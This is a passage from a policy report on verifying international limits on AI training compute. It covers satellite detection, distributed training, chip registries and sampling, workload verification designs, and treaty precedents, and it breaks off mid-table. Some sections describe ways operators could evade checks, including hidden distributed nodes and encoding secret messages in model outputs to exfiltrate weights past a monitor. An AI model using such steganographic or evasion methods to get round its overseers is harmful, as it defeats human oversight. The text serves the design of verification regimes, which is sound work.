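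Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would limit training compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets it at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Aguirre, both set it at 10^27. The table shows how large a site would have to be to reach each limit in 30 days, using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents.

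| Proposal | Training limit | H100-equivalents needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW |

Satellites would probably miss a site large enough to break the strictest limit, even if nobody had tried to hide it. Breaking the 10^25 limit would take a site about as small as satellites can find. Breaking the 10^27 limit in a month would take a site drawing a gigawatt of power, about a hundred times the size at which detection becomes difficult, so hiding it is hardly plausible.

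Longer runs let smaller sites reach a given amount of compute. A container with 100 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 operations in about ten months. A site with 100,000 would reach 10^27 in the same time, and Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing a site of that size would be difficult but not impossible. A site with 10,000 would take about eight years to reach 10^27, and its chips would probably be obsolete by then.

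A loose limit on training compute is easier to check from outside, but it permits much larger runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow many of these models, while a limit of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit all of them, along with runs down to a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. Governments that believe today's largest models are already close to dangerous would therefore need a limit too low to check well by satellite.

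The proposals with loose limits also set stricter rules that cover smaller sites. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for clusters that can perform 10^17 operations a second (about 100 H100s), and Aguirre for those that can perform 10^18 (about 1,000 H100s). Satellites might be enough to enforce the ban on the largest training runs, but they would miss many of the clusters that would need licences.

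### How progress lowers the limit

A limit that corresponds to a visible site today may not do so for long. To keep a given capability out of reach as algorithms improve, a regime has to keep lowering its limit. If the number of operations needed falls by a constant factor *r* each year, the time for a hundredfold fall is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(*r*)

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, it will fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. At a sixfold rate, this would take about 2.6 years. A capability that now requires 10^26 operations, or 100,000 H100-equivalents running for a month, would then require 10^24 operations, or 1,000 H100-equivalents for the same time. A site with 100,000 is difficult to hide, but satellites would probably miss one with 1,000 even without concealment.

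Both rates are uncertain, because the threefold rate extrapolates a historical trend and the sixfold rate assumes faster progress. The hundredfold fall would take 3.3 to 6.6 years if the first rate is between twofold and fourfold, and 2.1 to 3.3 years if the second is between fourfold and ninefold. These ranges illustrate how sensitive the result is to the rates and are not measured margins of error. An average over many models may also be a poor guide to the specific capability a treaty is meant to prevent, and a single discovery could lower the requirement suddenly.

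More efficient chips also make hidden data centres harder to detect. Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, which depend on how much electricity a site uses rather than how many operations it performs. If new chips performed twice as many operations for the same power, a 10 MW site would hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, and a run of 10^25 operations in a month would need about 5 MW instead of 10. This effect multiplies with that of better algorithms, so the visible size of a dangerous project could fall faster than either trend alone suggests.

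A treaty could try to slow this down by restricting research. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, a draft treaty article connected with a book on the dangers of superintelligence, would restrict research into making AI development more efficient, distributing training, and training on consumer hardware. A non-participant would not have to follow these rules, and could use research that its own scientists produced or that others had already published. The restrictions might still slow it down if most relevant researchers worked in participating countries, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of this effect to future work.

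### Training across many small sites

A developer can train one model using groups of chips, called nodes, in different buildings. In this method, called distributed training, each node uses a different part of the data to calculate how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change. The nodes then combine their results and continue.

Communication between nodes is the main obstacle. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter, one exchange involves 200 gigabytes. Sending that at 1 gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes, and ordinary training may need many thousands of exchanges. Network speed matters less if the nodes can work for longer between exchanges or compress what they send.

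Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, reported in February of that year that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had found a way for distributed training to use bandwidth 100 times more efficiently. In the example above, a hundredfold reduction would cut the average time for an exchange from 27 minutes to 16 seconds. Import AI observed that such methods undermine the common assumption in AI policy that governments can control AI development by monitoring large data centres.

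Published experiments have shown that distributed training works, but not at the scale of the largest models. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that extrapolates from these experiments to larger networks. As of April 2026, nobody had attempted training at the scales it covers, so the simulator could overestimate or underestimate what a secret network could achieve.

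MIRI ran the simulation to test the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which requires registration for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together. Distributed training by unregistered nodes was therefore already illegal under the draft, but it was hard to prove because the owner of a small node could deny that it was part of a larger network.

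The draft used 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the connections AI developers normally use. MIRI decided this was not enough and added a limit on memory. Chips differ in how much memory they have for their speed, so under the old rule a node could combine modest computing power with a lot of memory, which is useful for training large models. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would now also need to register.

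In MIRI's simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain it. The organisers would have to buy chips and rent premises on a large scale without anyone noticing the payments. They would also have to trust every technician, even though the draft agreement offers protection and rewards to people who report illegal projects. If inspectors found one node, they might be able to trace its connections to others.

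This makes a secret frontier-scale project look very difficult, but the argument is weaker for a run that only just exceeds the limit. By the formula above, a node of 16 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in a month. Around 60 nodes would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 in that time if spreading the work caused no loss of efficiency. Some efficiency would be lost in practice, but even several hundred nodes would need far fewer technicians and much less money than tens of thousands. Protection against smaller violations depends mostly on how few chips remain outside the regime.

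Several of MIRI's safeguards also depend on states participating. The parties would begin by finding and registering most existing AI chips, and would allow inspections of suspicious sites. A non-participating state would do neither, and its developers would have little need for thousands of hidden nodes if they could use a large data centre openly. MIRI's rules are more relevant to outsiders that operate secretly inside participating countries, where local authorities can trace payments, question technicians and inspect premises, whoever runs the project.

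### The case for tracking chips

Distributed training strengthens the case for tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents could divide them among 100 sites of 1,000 each. Satellites would probably miss every site, but the project would still have to acquire 100,000 chips. Chip accounting can detect a purchase of that size regardless of how many sites the chips are spread across.

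The limits of satellite images are another reason to track chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be able to use visual and infrared images within a year, but doubt that these can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and warn that even other industrial buildings may look similar. A chip's model number shows that it is an AI chip before anyone has switched it on. Tracking also works better when the limit falls, because a registry follows each chip individually.

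Tracking chips cannot fully replace searching for buildings, because it starts too late for chips already sold, and perhaps a million H100-equivalents of these have no traceable owner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that work should continue on all three of their problems. They add that detection, though the weakest part, need not get most of the effort, because progress may be easier elsewhere.

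If a non-participant makes its own chips, other states could watch its chip factories instead. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a chip factory to remain larger and easier to detect than the data centres a regime would need to find at the same compute threshold. Satellite images could therefore reveal a new or expanded factory, but not how many working chips it produced or where those chips went.

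## What can inspectors verify if they are let in?

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips and read their serial numbers, which no satellite can do. With the right equipment, the inspector can also check what the chips have been computing. A non-participant has no duty to allow this, but it may accept a visit as a condition of buying chips, sign an agreement covering one site or one shipment, or enter a standing arrangement without joining the regime. Nuclear inspectors have worked under such agreements for more than fifty years.

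### Nuclear inspections outside the main treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, but they accept item-specific safeguards, which cover only the material, plants and equipment that each agreement names. The IAEA's rules for these agreements date from 1965, before the NPT, and appear in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Suppliers often insisted on such agreements, as Canada did when it sold Pakistan a power reactor and the United States did for a small research reactor in Israel.

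India has put all the facilities it designates as civilian under safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, while Israel and Pakistan accept inspections only of the facilities they declare. India also has an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement on information and access, as IAEA (2023) notes. The IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in all three countries remained in peaceful use in 2024, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. That conclusion can be perfectly correct and still reveal nothing about the countries' nuclear weapons, which they developed at other sites. (Israel neither confirms nor denies having any.)

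An agreement covering one data centre would have the same limit. Inspectors could confirm that its 20,000 imported H100s had not been used in a forbidden training run, while a second data centre carried out that run on domestic chips. The inspected chips might even help by taking over ordinary work, which would free the domestic chips for the forbidden run. Critics of India's 2008 nuclear deal similarly argued that imported fuel for civilian reactors would leave more of India's own uranium for weapons.

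Taiwan accepts much wider inspections, although it does not belong to the IAEA. It ratified the NPT in 1970, but Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the IAEA stopped accepting Taipei as China's representative that December. Inspections have continued since then under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. The IAEA treats its relations with Taipei as non-governmental, which lets it inspect without recognising Taiwan as a state. Inspections alone had not ended Taiwan's secret weapons work. In 1988 the United States used its influence as Taiwan's main nuclear supplier and protector to make it shut down a research reactor, after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA about the work defected.

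A compute regime might need a similar arrangement for Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips the regime would have to count, but few governments recognise Taiwan, so it probably could not sign a treaty between states.

### How American end-use checks work

The United States already inspects some exported goods as a condition of sale. In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is legitimate or that it has the goods and uses them as promised. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps:

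1. A specialist at the Bureau studies shipping records, licences and intelligence reports and selects a high-risk shipment.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and officials arrange the visit with the US embassy.
3. An officer visits the shipment's final destination and collects evidence.
4. The specialist recommends a rating and a supervisor reviews it. "Favourable" means that the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" that there are signs of misuse or diversion, and "unverified" that the officer could not complete the check.
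5. The Bureau puts buyers with either of the two bad ratings on a watch list. It also opens an investigative lead on an unfavourable buyer and considers an unverified one for its public Unverified List.

The second step gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The host government can also refuse the visit. In October 2022 the Bureau announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would start the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List, and that tighter restrictions could follow after another 60 days. The officers still have no right of entry, but the buyer can lose its supplies if the visit is refused.

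The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 completed checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment. These figures cover all controlled products, not just AI chips. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Bureau selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to mainland China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or roughly one in 10,000.

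The Chinese figures come from a second audit, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). It found that the Bureau had neglected even these few checks. Over five years, the Bureau had selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks. The auditors found 99 of these cases still open, including 23 in which nobody had made the visit. The Bureau's managers learned of this only from the audit.

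Some checks are refused or fail. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, officers carried out 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. They found signs of a violation in 38 and could not complete 94, about one in seven. An unverified rating may mean that the buyer was hiding something, or only that the officer could not find the office.

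Specialists choose shipments that look suspicious, so their results cannot be used to estimate how many exported chips are missing overall. The auditors also found that one specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months while another went back five years. A random sample would give a better estimate, though visits would probably find fewer diverted chips per dollar than pings would.

### Counting chips by random sample

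Suppose that a registry lists a million chips in a country and 1 per cent of them are missing. If inspectors pick one chip from the list at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the owner can produce it. The chance that the owner can produce all of *n* randomly chosen chips is 0.99^*n*, so:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.99^*n*

If 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 299 from the register has a 1 − 0.99^299, or about 95 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. If the inspectors find all 299, they can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing.

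A sample of 299 chips works about as well for a registry of ten million as for one of a million, but 1 per cent of ten million is 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. To detect a fixed number of missing chips, inspectors therefore need a bigger sample as the registry grows. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing, they would have to check about 3,000 chips out of a million, or about 30,000 out of ten million. A thousand H100s running for about a month could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues.

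The inspectors must choose the chips themselves and give the owner too little time to borrow replacements or move chips between sites. They also need more than a printed serial number to identify a chip, since smugglers have copied serial numbers before. A missing chip does not prove diversion, because owners throw away chips that fail. Unless the registry records destroyed chips, inspectors will find some missing even in a country that has diverted none.

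Inspectors who sample chips from a registry cannot find chips that were never registered. If a state has 100,000 registered chips and another 50,000 that it smuggled in or made itself, inspectors could account for all 100,000 and still know nothing about the other 50,000. To detect those, they would have to search places where the registry lists no chips, or rely on outside evidence from suppliers, satellites and informants.

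### Checking what the chips computed

Even a perfect count does not show how the owner used the chips. A chip's working memory holds only its current job, so an inspector who arrives in June cannot look inside it to learn what it computed in March. Workload verification therefore depends on evidence recorded at the time. Most designs follow four steps:

1. **Record.** Equipment in the chip, or on the cables around it, records evidence of the work.
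2. **Commit.** The equipment turns each record into a hash, a short code calculated from the whole record. Any change to the record produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the record. The inspector receives the hash and the operator keeps the record.
3. **Select.** The inspector later picks hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. The operator cannot substitute false records, because their hashes would not match.
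4. **Re-run.** Computers in a secure setting repeat the declared computation and compare the results. The inspector learns whether they match and whether the work was allowed, but does not see the data.

As with counting chips, inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of records. If 1 per cent of an operator's records are false, and a check always detects a false record, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

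*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an influential early design. Special firmware on AI chips would save snapshots of each chip's memory, including some of the model's parameters, at random times during training and keep a hash of each snapshot. The operator would store a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and ask the operator for transcripts that explained the hashes. Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would need a way to test a transcript by repeating only parts of the run.

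The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the run and how often they saved snapshots. A run of 10^25 operations completed in 30 days would need about 3,800 H100s, even at full speed. If the operator owned 100,000, nearly 4 per cent of its chips would have taken part. With an average of one snapshot every ten days, about 95 per cent of those would hold at least one. Inspecting around 63 randomly chosen chips a month would then give a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of the run. (Strictly, the guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit, because snapshots from before the limit prove nothing.)

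Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that the inspectors know about every chip and that the firmware works.

Shavit presented this as an outline with unsolved problems. One was that AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and the firmware had no simple way to identify which jobs to record. Until somebody solved this, operators would have to exempt some chips. The inspectors' conclusion would then cover only the chips the operator let them monitor, much as the IAEA's conclusion about India covers only the listed facilities.

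### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues broadened the approach in 2025, partly because a state may not trust firmware from a rival's chipmaker. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. The first uses security features inside the chips. The second uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and the third uses sensors that measure, for example, power consumption. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

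The layers based on people are the closest to ready. Inspectors could begin interviewing engineers without inventing anything, though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well this would work if the engineers were loyal and good at lying. Many of the technical parts do not exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to defeat them. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress.

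Some of that progress has come from sensors. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a program can use the electric current supplied to a chip to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for families of models it has not seen. Inspectors could instead record the electrical signature of each permitted job on the operator's own hardware and look for departures from it. The earlier studies of supercomputers involved no attempts at deception, and how stable the signatures stay over time is uncertain. A sensor exposes much less than a tap, but it still shows when an operator is training and for how long.

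### Watching what leaves the building

Several designs from 2026 focus on a data centre's connections to the outside, because a model trained secretly inside would be of little use until somebody got it out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that all traffic would have to pass through. The gateway would hash the contents of every message and send only the hashes to the inspector. It would also overwrite spare fields in the messages and release the messages on a fixed schedule, so that the operator could not hide information in the fields or the timing.

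Neither the operator nor the inspector has to trust the other's electronics. A glass splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspector. The operator could calculate the same hashes and confirm that the gateway was sending only those. Both sides can examine the glass, whereas a malicious change to a processor may be almost impossible to find.

Nobody had built the complete gateway by April 2026, but stock exchanges and military networks use similar taps, and other researchers have built a device that cleans traffic at high speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Installing gateways in hundreds of data centres, and testing them against professional attackers, would take longer.

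The largest known leak is through the AI's own answers. Inspectors who re-run a model to check its answers have to tolerate some mismatches, because tiny differences in rounding can change a word. An operator could encode a secret message by choosing among the tolerated answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the operator controls every answer and the chips are never idle.

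*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes this leak the thing to be measured. The inspector picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would probably have produced it. The more accurately the computation predicts each token, the less room remains for a hidden message. In information theory, the unexplained part is:

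unexplained bits = −log₂(predicted probability of the token)

A token that the computation gave a 50 per cent chance leaves one bit unexplained, while one with a 99.9 per cent chance leaves about 0.0014 bits. At that rate, exporting the one-terabyte model from the same cluster would take about five months instead of three days. The design offers three ways to repeat the computation without revealing it, but its prototype is still at the planning stage.

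### The re-run and its secrets

The re-run is the most sensitive step, because the records may contain customers' conversations, training data and the model itself. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, suggests doing the re-run in a secure area inside the operator's data centre. The area would hold at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each would repeat the same computation, and a result could leave only if they all agreed. The records would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

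The inspector's system would still handle the operator's secrets, and a dishonest inspector might try to leak them. For example, the system could deliberately produce a wrong answer, which would block the result and so send a one-bit signal. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance how many such faults to tolerate. He considers even a leak of a few bits from this area potentially serious, so the area would need stricter protection than the rest of the data centre.

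*Chip Use Verification*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, would allow an international agency to re-run declared work at the agency's own facility. The agency could guard that facility more easily, but the operator would have to send its data there. Governments would be unlikely to accept that for military systems.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the secure area unnecessary, because they let an operator prove mathematically that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data. They are still slow. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 300 such proofs would take the chip about 67 hours, and frontier models are much larger than the one tested.

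| Design | Built or tested | Still missing | Time to deploy | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory snapshots on the chip (2023) | An outline only | Firmware and a reliable way to test transcripts | No estimate | Model, data and settings if the re-run is insecure |
| Current sensors | Recognition of job types | Tests against operators who hide work | No estimate | Type and timing of jobs |
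| Gateway that hashes all traffic (2026) | Similar components, but no complete device | Hardware demonstration and attack tests | A few months for a demonstration | Little beyond hashes if the gateway works |
| Taps with a secure re-run on site (2026) | Some components | A complete system and its physical security | Weeks or months, as a design goal | Records inside the secure area |
| Limit on unexplained output (2026) | Nothing beyond the design | Prototype | No estimate | Records, if the enclosure for the re-run fails |

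Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a design requirement, not a forecast, and it explains why he prefers equipment that already exists. The draft also leaves open how to monitor training at reasonable cost. Chips that serve a model to users can work in groups of a few hundred, with a tap around each group. Training may need one boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on much faster internal connections, and nobody has shown that taps on those connections are practical at scale.

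*If Anyone Builds It* would require owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors need far simpler equipment to confirm that a rack has no power, and this check exposes almost no secrets. But the owner cannot use chips that are switched off, so only a state that had accepted very strict rules would be likely to agree.

All these designs except switching off require lasting cooperation. The operator must install equipment, keep records and let someone guard the building against hidden cables and radio links. A non-participant that admits inspectors for a day has done none of this. The inspectors can count its chips and question its staff, but they cannot reliably reconstruct last year's training runs.

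The designs also assume that the operator wants to look honest. Cankaya reasons that cheating does not pay when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

The same chance of detection would deter an outsider less than a participant. A participant caught cheating could lose the benefits of the whole agreement, while an outsider that had accepted inspections at one site might lose only the chips or services it had received in return.

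### Inspecting a site that nobody has declared

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the suspected state's territory, including at undeclared sites. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

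The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108. In the meantime, it must record vehicles leaving the site. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. Under rules known as managed access, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers or limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

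No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although its inspectors made thousands of routine visits and practised the procedure in exercises. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Members have preferred to ask each other for explanations. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but an unused procedure provides little evidence of that.

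A similar procedure for AI would be better at detecting chips than at establishing how they had been used. A site with 10,000 H100s has more than a thousand heavy servers, along with their cooling and power equipment, and removing them all in four and a half days without anyone noticing would be difficult. Stopping a training run takes minutes. Inspectors who arrived at an undeclared data centre could therefore establish that the chips existed, but the owner would have had time to delete the model or move it. The host would probably also want to switch off screens and cover network equipment under managed access. Finding the chips would be enough for a rule that requires owners to declare large clusters, but not for a limit on training.

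The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only its member states to admit challenge inspectors, so states that have not joined, such as Egypt and North Korea, can refuse them. A compute treaty would likewise bind only the states that joined it.

Those outside a monitoring regime can still invite inspectors. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it asked the United Nations in March 2013 to investigate an alleged chemical attack. Syria and the UN then argued about which sites the team could visit, and the inspectors did not reach Damascus until August. With a similar delay, an AI developer could finish a large training run before inspectors arrived.

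## What would bring a non-participant in?

A non-participant that lets inspectors into one site can still turn them away from the next. Joining the regime would open all of its sites, so its government will want something in return. Joining pays if:

chips + other benefits + assurance − restraint − disclosure > value of staying out − penalties

"Chips" is the value of the AI work a state could do with the chips available to members. "Assurance" is the value of knowing that rivals keep to the same limits. "Restraint" is the value of the work the rules forbid, and "disclosure" is the harm from showing secrets to inspectors. The value of staying out is the value of what the state could do with chips it owns, makes, rents or smuggles in.

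The table works this out for two imaginary states. All the numbers are invented and stand for billions of dollars a year.

| | State that imports its chips | State that makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, as a member | 50 | 60 |
| Other benefits | +5 | +5 |
| Assurance about rivals | +10 | +10 |
| Restraint | −15 | −25 |
| Disclosure | −5 | −15 |
| **Joining** | **45** | **35** |
| Chips, as an outsider | 15 | 50 |
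| Penalties | −5 | −5 |
| **Staying out** | **10** | **45** |

The importer gains a lot by joining, but only because exporters refuse to sell chips to outsiders. If it could buy the same chips either way, staying out would also be worth 45, and it would have no reason to join. The chip-maker stays out because losing imports lowers its payoff by only 10. Penalties would have to more than triple to persuade it to join. A rival's decision to join could persuade it more easily. If the chip-maker's main competitor joined and assurance rose from 10 to 25, joining would be worth 50 to the chip-maker and staying out 45.

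Real governments cannot estimate the value of most of these terms, and assurance is the hardest to estimate. Scher and colleagues write that many experts think there is around a 10 per cent chance that AI advances will cause human extinction. A government that believed this would give up a great deal to know that its rivals had stopped, while one that thought a competitor was exaggerating the danger might give up nothing.

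### Proposals that reward joining

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the largest training runs and help monitor whether each state met them. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state that refused or failed to meet the safeguards, but they could resume sales if it later complied.

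Members would first set up a chip registry, then a chain of custody that makes the latest holder responsible for a missing chip, and then require security features in the chips. They would withhold chips only in the fourth and last stage. Few governments would need to agree at the start, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects these governments to support the scheme partly out of self-interest, because once they had regulated their own developers, they would not want to lose business to a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven.

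The Secure Chips Agreement would give chip importers a reason to join. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with US allies and without China, the most important chip-maker outside the alliance.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead have the United States and China as founding members. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and computers. These restrictions go much further than Belfield's agreement, which covers less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. They would give even a state with no interest in AI a reason to join.

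Members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and keep running existing AI models under supervision. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, suggests that members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and that richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would also ban imports of AI services developed outside the coalition, to prevent companies that spend nothing on safety or compliance from undercutting companies that do spend money on them.

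Under the draft, outsiders could get compute only by renting chips in member states, unless the members banned that too. Those chips would be supervised, so an outsider that rented them would have to obey the training limits even though it hadn't joined.

The terms for leaving would make joining less attractive to chip-making states, which are already the hardest to persuade. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the proposal, requires a departing member to give 12 months' notice. During that time, it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over to the treaty's agency. A chip-making state that joined would therefore risk losing its whole chip industry if it later withdrew.

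Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a third approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models, by checking whether each state's laws and regulators met international standards. If a jurisdiction was not certified, other states could ban imports from it of any goods whose supply chains include AI, and could withhold specialised chips from it. The proposal is partly modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national aviation regulators rather than airlines.

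An import ban could influence even a state that makes all the chips it needs, because the ban would hurt that state's other exporters. If the ban raised the chip-making state's penalties in the table from 5 to 20, staying out would be worth only 30, and the state would join. But a customs officer cannot tell whether a car's designers used AI.

### How earlier treaties treated trade with outsiders

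The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to non-members from 1993. It also provided for a ban on imports of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators.

As an exception, paragraph 8 of the article let members trade with a state that had not joined if a meeting of the parties found that the state fully complied with the protocol's controls and it had submitted data to show this. A compute regime could use the same rule for a state that accepted inspections but could not join for political reasons, and it might suit Taiwan.

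By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol. The trade rules probably helped, but the parties also agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Industry was also finding substitutes for the banned chemicals. A state that gives up large training runs has no comparable substitute, so it would probably sacrifice more than a state that gave up those chemicals.

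Experience with the protocol is also relevant to the import ban that Trager and co-authors propose. Under Article 4, the parties had to consider banning products made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A ban on goods designed with the help of AI would face the same problem, so a ban on AI services or chips would be easier to enforce.

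The Chemical Weapons Convention has stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals. Members may not send non-members anything on Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. The treaty has also banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since April 2000. Members may still sell non-members Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, if the buyer's government certifies what the chemicals are for and promises not to pass them on.

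These limits influenced the United States before they took effect. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force. But the industry also had other reasons for supporting the convention. The same limits did not persuade Egypt, which links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons. Egypt mainly wants assurance, which the limits do not provide.

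Nuclear suppliers have been less consistent. The NPT requires safeguards on nuclear material that its members export to states without recognised nuclear weapons, but the safeguards need to cover only the material supplied. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India could not accept this condition and keep its weapons programme.

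In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, India gained access to foreign fuel and reactors without joining the NPT or limiting its arsenal. Pakistan then asked for similar treatment. China later supplied Pakistan with more reactors, arguing that a deal made before China joined the group covered them.

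The exemption brought more Indian plants under inspection, which decades of denying India nuclear goods had not achieved. But it also showed that a state that can hold out long enough may eventually get the goods on better terms, and a chip-maker considering whether to join a compute regime would probably notice this.

### What a regime would have to offer

A state that joins early must restrain itself before it knows whether its rivals will do the same. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by binding no state until at least 11 had ratified it. Together, those states had to account for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals.

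A two-thirds rule based on compute alone would work badly because the United States might meet it by itself. Five American companies own more than two-thirds of the compute that Epoch AI could trace. A compute treaty could also require a minimum number of states, or require ratification by the countries that make chips. But the second option would give each of those countries a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and it has still not come into force 30 years after it opened for signature.

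Outsiders would also want to know who controls the regime and who sees their secrets. The two versions of the MIRI proposal differ greatly on these questions.

| | Version by Scher and colleagues | Version from If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
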